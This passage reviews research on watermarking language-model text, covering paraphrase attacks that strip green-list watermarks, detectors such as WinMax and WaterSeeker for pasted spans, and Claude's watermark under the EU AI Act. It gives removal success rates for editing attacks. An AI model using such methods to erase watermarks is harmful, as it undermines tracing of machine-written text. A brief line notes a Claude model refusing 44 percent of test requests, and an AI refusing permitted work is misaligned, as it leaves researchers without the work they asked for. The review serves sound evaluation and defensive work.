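
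*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions and found problems with each. In 4,555 tests, language models could always tell which of two starting texts an edited text came from, even after hundreds of changes, so the edited texts had not become random good answers. Automatic judges were also unreliable at deciding whether an edit had preserved quality. Compared with human judgments, the best one scored 77 percent on F1, a combined measure of accuracy.

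On average, the attacks removed a watermark from 26 percent of texts. Excluding texts that human reviewers thought had become worse lowered this estimate to 10 percent. The most successful of seven editing methods removed the green-list watermark from 57 percent of texts, but no method exceeded 23 percent when damaged texts were excluded.

These figures weaken the practical case against watermarks more than the theoretical one. The theorem's conclusion follows if its assumptions hold, and better models may come closer to meeting them. An edited text can also lose its watermark but keep the plot or argument of its original, and so remain traceable. The average of 10 percent includes several methods that hardly worked, while a real attacker would choose a good one. Against one of the other watermarks, the best method still succeeded 49 percent of the time after review. The review was small,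 with ten volunteers and at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and method.

Some recent papers aim only for watermarks that survive limited rewriting. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) treats the impossibility of surviving unlimited rewriting as proven. *Look It Up* (2026), which hides a message in short texts, allows an attacker to edit at most 10 percent of the tokens. It excludes heavy paraphrasing because a model that can replace nearly all the wording could write a new text without a watermark. That is a fair reason to limit the edits considered, but it doesn't cover someone who wants a powerful watermarked model to produce the content and a weaker model to reword it.

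### How green-list watermarks have done since

Light edits are no longer much of a problem for the green-list watermark, at least as measured by AUC. In *ByteMark*, randomly deleting about 15 percent of the words left its AUC above 0.95, as did inserting 15 percent more tokens.

Full paraphrasing does more damage. *OpenStamp* (2026) tested a version of the green-list watermark that is trained into the model itself. After an instruction-following model paraphrased the texts, the AUC was 0.95 on both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, but at a false positive rate of 1 percent the detector caught only 60 percent of the paraphrased texts.

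Niess and Kern (2024), in *Ensemble Watermarks for Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness in the ordinary green-list watermark, which their detector identified in only 49 percent of texts after paraphrasing. Adding two other patterns, one in the first letters of sentences and one in words related to the senses and the body, raised detection to 95 percent. But the extra patterns further constrain the model's writing, so the two watermarks do not affect quality equally.

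Researchers have interpreted such rates very differently. Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *Mark My Words*, found that paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 removed the best watermarks 60 percent of the time, but concluded that watermarks were ready for deployment. They reasoned that a student who uses a model to save time may not bother with a sophisticated attack. *SoK* (2025), a survey of whether watermarks are ready for deployment, is more pessimistic, saying that all types are still vulnerable to paraphrasing and reordering. Watermarks that a model has learned through training can be especially fragile. In *Mark Your LLM* (2025), rewriting by GPT-3.5 removed them from nearly all texts generated by fine-tuned models.

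The most promising alternative is to tie the watermark to meaning instead of exact words, since a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning. In the *OpenStamp* test, SIR, an older method that chooses green tokens by the meaning of the preceding text, had a detection rate of about 75 percent, compared with 60 percent for the learned green-list version. *Beyond Semantic Narrowing* (2026) introduces HammingMark, which also uses meaning, and reports detection rates of 82 to 97 percent after paraphrasing and rewriting of whole documents, again at a false positive rate of 1 percent. These rates are only roughly comparable with the *OpenStamp* results because the two papers used different texts and models.

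A better detector can also help without any change to the watermark. Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, report that existing detectors perform much worse on short texts and after several rounds of paraphrasing. Their detector uses the number of green tokens, where they fall, and how the pattern changes over successive paraphrases. Its AUC was more than 10 to 15 percentage points higher than that of simple z-score thresholds and some neural detectors.

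## Finding watermarked passages inside longer documents

Pasting a watermarked paragraph into a long report leaves the watermark intact, but the plain z-test counts green tokens over the whole document, so the surrounding human writing dilutes the signal. If watermarked text makes up a share f of the document, the expected z-score of the whole document is √f times that of the watermarked text alone. It is half as high when f is 25 percent and about two thirds lower when f is 10 percent.

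Kirchenbauer and colleagues simulated mixed documents with a copy-paste test. They inserted spans of watermarked text into the human-written text that had originally followed the same prompt, varying the number of spans and the share of the document that was watermarked. The label CP-3-10%, for example, means three spans that together make up 10 percent of the document. In a document of 1,000 tokens, each span is about 33 tokens long.

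### How WinMax works

To find such spans, Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed WinMax, which calculates a z-score for every continuous stretch of the text and reports the highest. If p_k is the number of green tokens among the first k tokens, then

z_WinMax = max over all i < j of [(p_j − p_i) − γ(j − i)] / √(γ(1−γ)(j − i))

Here p_j − p_i is the number of green tokens in the window and j − i is its length, so this is the ordinary z-test applied to every window. It requires no change to how the model generates text.

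Suppose γ = 0.25 and a 1,000-token document contains one watermarked span of 100 tokens, half of them green. The whole document should have about 275 green tokens, compared with 250 expected by chance, which gives a z-score of only 1.8. A window covering exactly the watermarked span has 50 green tokens, compared with 25 expected by chance, which gives a z-score of 5.8.

*WaterSeeker* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows why the window that exactly covers the watermarked span has the highest expected score. While the window lies inside the span, its expected score grows with the square root of its length. Each token beyond the span adds noise but no signal, so the expected score falls.

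WinMax works less well when the watermarked text is scattered. If the 100 tokens are split into three equal pieces, a window around one piece scores only about 3.3. A window around all three pieces gets a higher score only if they are close enough together to fit in fewer than 300 tokens.

### The cost of searching so many windows

A 1,000-token document contains about 500,000 windows, and some will have unusually many green tokens by chance. With γ = 0.25, k green tokens in a row have a z-score of √(3k), so a run of four scores about 3.5 and a run of six about 4.2. If the colours are independent, about 95 percent of human texts of this length contain a run of four, and about one in six contains a run of six.

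Human text rarely scores above 4 on the plain test, but with WinMax, a threshold of 4 would flag at least a sixth of 1,000-token human documents as watermarked. The 33-token piece with a score of 3.3 would not stand out.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore calibrated WinMax on human text, choosing the threshold that gives the desired false positive rate. Longer documents need a higher threshold because they contain more windows. Calibration also limits how strict the detector can be, because some false positive rates are too low to measure by counting, and the normal curve used for a single z-score can't estimate them for WinMax.

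WinMax clearly beat the plain test when 10 percent of the tokens were watermarked, but performed about as well when the share was larger. The search was therefore worthwhile only when little of the text was watermarked. This makes sense because a larger share also raises the plain test's score, which leaves less room for improvement. In the example above, a span of 250 tokens would raise the whole document's plain z-score to about 4.6.

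Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tried a detector based on runs of green tokens. In human text, each further green token in a run has probability γ, so long runs are rare. The detector counts the runs of each length and uses a chi-squared test to compare these counts with those expected by chance. They hoped that a few unusually long runs would reveal a pasted passage, but none of the versions they tried beat the plain test. Like the plain test, the run-length test pools its counts over the whole document, so human text probably dilutes its signal.

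### A conflict in the reported results

The paper gives two incompatible results for the plain test on mixed text. Its summary of contributions reports an AUC above 0.95 when 150 of 600 tokens (25 percent) are watermarked. But for documents with the same percentage of watermarked text, the results section reports an AUC below 0.85 at 600 tokens and below 0.7 at 200.

A rough calculation suggests that the lower figures belong to documents with 10 percent watermarked text. If half the watermarked tokens are green and the scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, the expected AUC values are:

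| Document length | 25% watermarked | 10% watermarked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 tokens | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 600 tokens | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The results section probably names the wrong setting, and the paper's bar chart of these results is further evidence of this. At both lengths, all four bars for 25 percent come before all four bars for 10 percent. The order of the seeding schemes and span counts changes between the two lengths, which suggests that Kirchenbauer and colleagues sorted the bars by height.

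This also affects the paper's conclusion that pasting weakens detection much more than machine paraphrasing does. Paraphrasing 600-token texts lowered the AUC by less than 0.1. If the AUC stayed above 0.95 when 25 percent of the document was watermarked, pasting was much more damaging than paraphrasing only when 10 percent was.

### Comparison with other detectors

Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared the watermark with three other ways of detecting machine-written text:

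- Retrieval stores everything a model writes and checks whether a new text resembles a stored one. They used BM25, a search formula that scores shared words and gives rare words more weight.
- RADAR is a classifier trained in competition with a paraphrasing model, so that it learns to recognise rewritten machine text.
- DetectGPT makes slightly altered copies of a text, 100 in this experiment, and checks whether a language model gives the original a higher probability than the copies. This tends to be true of machine-written text.

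The original passages were 1,000 tokens long. Retrieval matched or beat the watermark after paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 or Dipper, and RADAR also did fairly well. On mixed text, the watermark beat retrieval and RADAR at false positive rates below 10 percent, and WinMax had the largest advantage when only 10 percent of the text was watermarked. DetectGPT did poorly throughout, and on long paraphrased texts it tended to score human writing higher than machine writing.

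When 10 percent of the text came from the model, watermark detection improved as documents got longer, but retrieval and RADAR eventually got worse. Kirchenbauer and colleagues attribute this decline to the growing amount of surrounding text, which made the whole document less similar to the model's original output. In the June 2023 version, they concluded that only watermarking kept improving reliably under strong attacks. In the version published in 2024, they claimed more narrowly that only WinMax reached the desired reliability.

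### Was the comparison fair?

Kirchenbauer and colleagues pasted machine-written spans into human text to test the watermark and RADAR, but into another machine-written text, the watermarked response to the same prompt, to test retrieval and DetectGPT. They admit that they did this mostly for convenience, but argue that it probably favoured retrieval because the surrounding text resembled the stored output. That seems reasonable, so the choice is unlikely to explain why retrieval lost.

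The DetectGPT result is hard to interpret because the same model had written the whole document, so the test shows little about how DetectGPT handles a mixture of human and machine writing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues were also unsure why DetectGPT did so badly on LLaMA's text, which is a reason not to extend the result to similar detectors.

RADAR can read only 512 tokens, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues cut every longer document to that length. If a single 100-token span is placed at random in a 1,000-token document, about 43 percent of the time it lies entirely in the part that was cut, where no classifier could find it. They also used a version of RADAR trained to detect text from Vicuna, but most of the texts came from LLaMA. However, RADAR had previously transferred well between models.

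The comparison was also uneven because only the watermark had a detector designed for short passages. Retrieval compared the whole document with stored outputs, but a system could also search one passage at a time, as plagiarism checkers do. This would raise the false positive rate, as searching many windows does for WinMax, but it might remove much of the watermark's advantage when only 10 percent of the document is watermarked.

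The test's small database also helped retrieval, because a larger one offers more chances for a false match. A real provider would have to store every response, which is expensive and raises privacy problems. The comparison supports using watermarks to find pasted passages, but it does not show that they are the most reliable method overall.

### Later methods for locating watermarked text

Zhao and Wang (2024), in *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts*, use one method to test whether a long document contains a watermarked segment and another, called AOL, to estimate where it is through online learning. They report much better accuracy than baseline methods on three watermarks, including the green-list watermark and Unigram-Watermark.

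WaterSeeker is designed to speed up the search. It first averages the token scores over a sliding window of 50 tokens and picks out regions that score unusually high for that document. It then tests many possible start and end points near the edges of each region. This avoids a full search of the parts that look like ordinary human writing.

Pan and colleagues tested it on 10,000-token Wikipedia passages, half of them containing one watermarked span of 100 to 400 tokens. For the green-list watermark on Llama-2-7B, the results were:

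| Detector | Watermarked texts missed | Human texts flagged | Time per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain z-test | 98.3% | 0% | Not reported |
| WinMax | 19.3% | 1.7% | 1,632 seconds |
| WinMax, every 50th window length | 22.0% | 1.7% | 34 seconds |
| WaterSeeker | 21.3% | 1.7% | 1.75 seconds |

The plain test is nearly useless here, while WaterSeeker finds almost as many passages as WinMax in about a thousandth of the time. Much of WinMax's 27 minutes probably comes from how Pan and colleagues programmed it. A 10,000-token text has about 50 million windows, but compiled code can check them all in seconds, because with running totals each window takes only a few arithmetic operations.

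A false positive rate of 1.7 percent is also too high for accusing individual writers. The test counted any overlap with the real span as a successful detection, so a detected passage did not always have the right boundaries. The spans WaterSeeker marked had an average overlap score of 0.675 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.713 for WinMax.

These methods look for continuous passages, but after thorough editing the surviving watermark may be scattered over isolated tokens. In *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied how well a detector can locate these tokens when the text carries the Gumbel-max watermark, which uses keyed random numbers to choose each token without changing its overall probability.

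Their theory describes what happens as the text length n grows. The share of tokens that still carry the watermark shrinks like n^(−p). The probability that the model picks anything but its top choice shrinks like n^(−q), and the number of rare alternatives grows like n^α. Apart from borderline cases, a detector can tell that the text contains some watermark if

p + q < 1 and 2p + q − α < 1

To name some tokens that carry it, with a share of mistakes that shrinks towards zero, the conditions are

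p + q < 1 and p < α

The second pair is stricter. For example, with p = 0.3, q = 0.2 and α = 0.1, a detector can detect a watermark but cannot reliably identify any of the tokens that carry it. Blanchet and colleagues also proved that classifying every token correctly is never possible in their setting.

The limits on locating watermarked tokens apply to rules that judge each token by its own score. A detector can locate a pasted passage more easily because it can combine evidence from neighbouring tokens. For scattered fragments, Blanchet and colleagues propose SPOT, which selects only tokens with extreme scores and adjusts the cutoff to limit mistakes. SPOT located watermarked tokens better than AOL and another method, WISER, after random substitutions, insertions and deletions.

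### Claude's watermark and the EU rule

Mixed documents are now a practical problem for text watermarks. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. Anthropic responded by watermarking the text of new Claude models with a version of SynthID-Text (*How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, and users cannot turn it off.

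*Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) reported that providers had until 2 December to make older models comply. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists models as old as Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens.

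Anthropic also warns that its detector may miss text that is very short, mixed with other writing, or heavily edited, paraphrased or translated. When Claude edits a person's writing, the result can carry a watermark, though Anthropic says that correcting only grammar and punctuation may leave too few of Claude's word choices to detect. A positive result means that Claude probably processed some of the text, but it does not show who wrote it.

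The text detector is available only in a private preview. Anthropic offers it to eligible regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to some companies that must check their own Claude output. Others can register their interest. Anthropic gives no error rates in either document and does not say whether the detector searches for watermarked passages within a longer text.

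Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) report in *Watermarks Without Verification* that no other provider had published such figures by September either. They also found little published evidence on error rates for human text that a model has edited. Since they could not test Claude's detector, they tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the SynthID-Text detector caught 39 percent of prose passages at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 percent at 400. On code, its AUC was only 0.55 to 0.57, close to chance.

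Nobody had edited those passages or mixed them with other writing. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, pasting a 400-token passage into a document of 1,600 tokens would cut the detection rate from about 57 to about 14 percent, unless the detector searched for the passage. Claude's results could be better or worse, because Nemecek and colleagues used a detector that averages the token scores, although a trained one is available, and Anthropic has not disclosed the strength of its watermark.

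Desyatirikov tried to confirm the watermark using only Claude's responses. The planned test on Claude Fable 5.1 was inconclusive because the model refused 44 percent of the requests and refused some kinds of prompt more than others. Claude Sonnet 5 gave clearer evidence. After Anthropic added it to the list of watermarked models, its word choices on the same prompts showed a pattern that had been absent in September. This suggests that Sonnet 5's text is watermarked, but the test did not measure how often the detector makes mistakes.

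A document may also contain text from several companies' models. Each company that watermarks text uses its own method and keys, and there is no shared detector, so Anthropic's detector can find only Claude's passages. Nemecek and colleagues call for independent audits, published error rates and a way to dispute results. If Anthropic's detector wrongly attributes someone's writing to Claude, that person can currently challenge the result only through Anthropic's tools.
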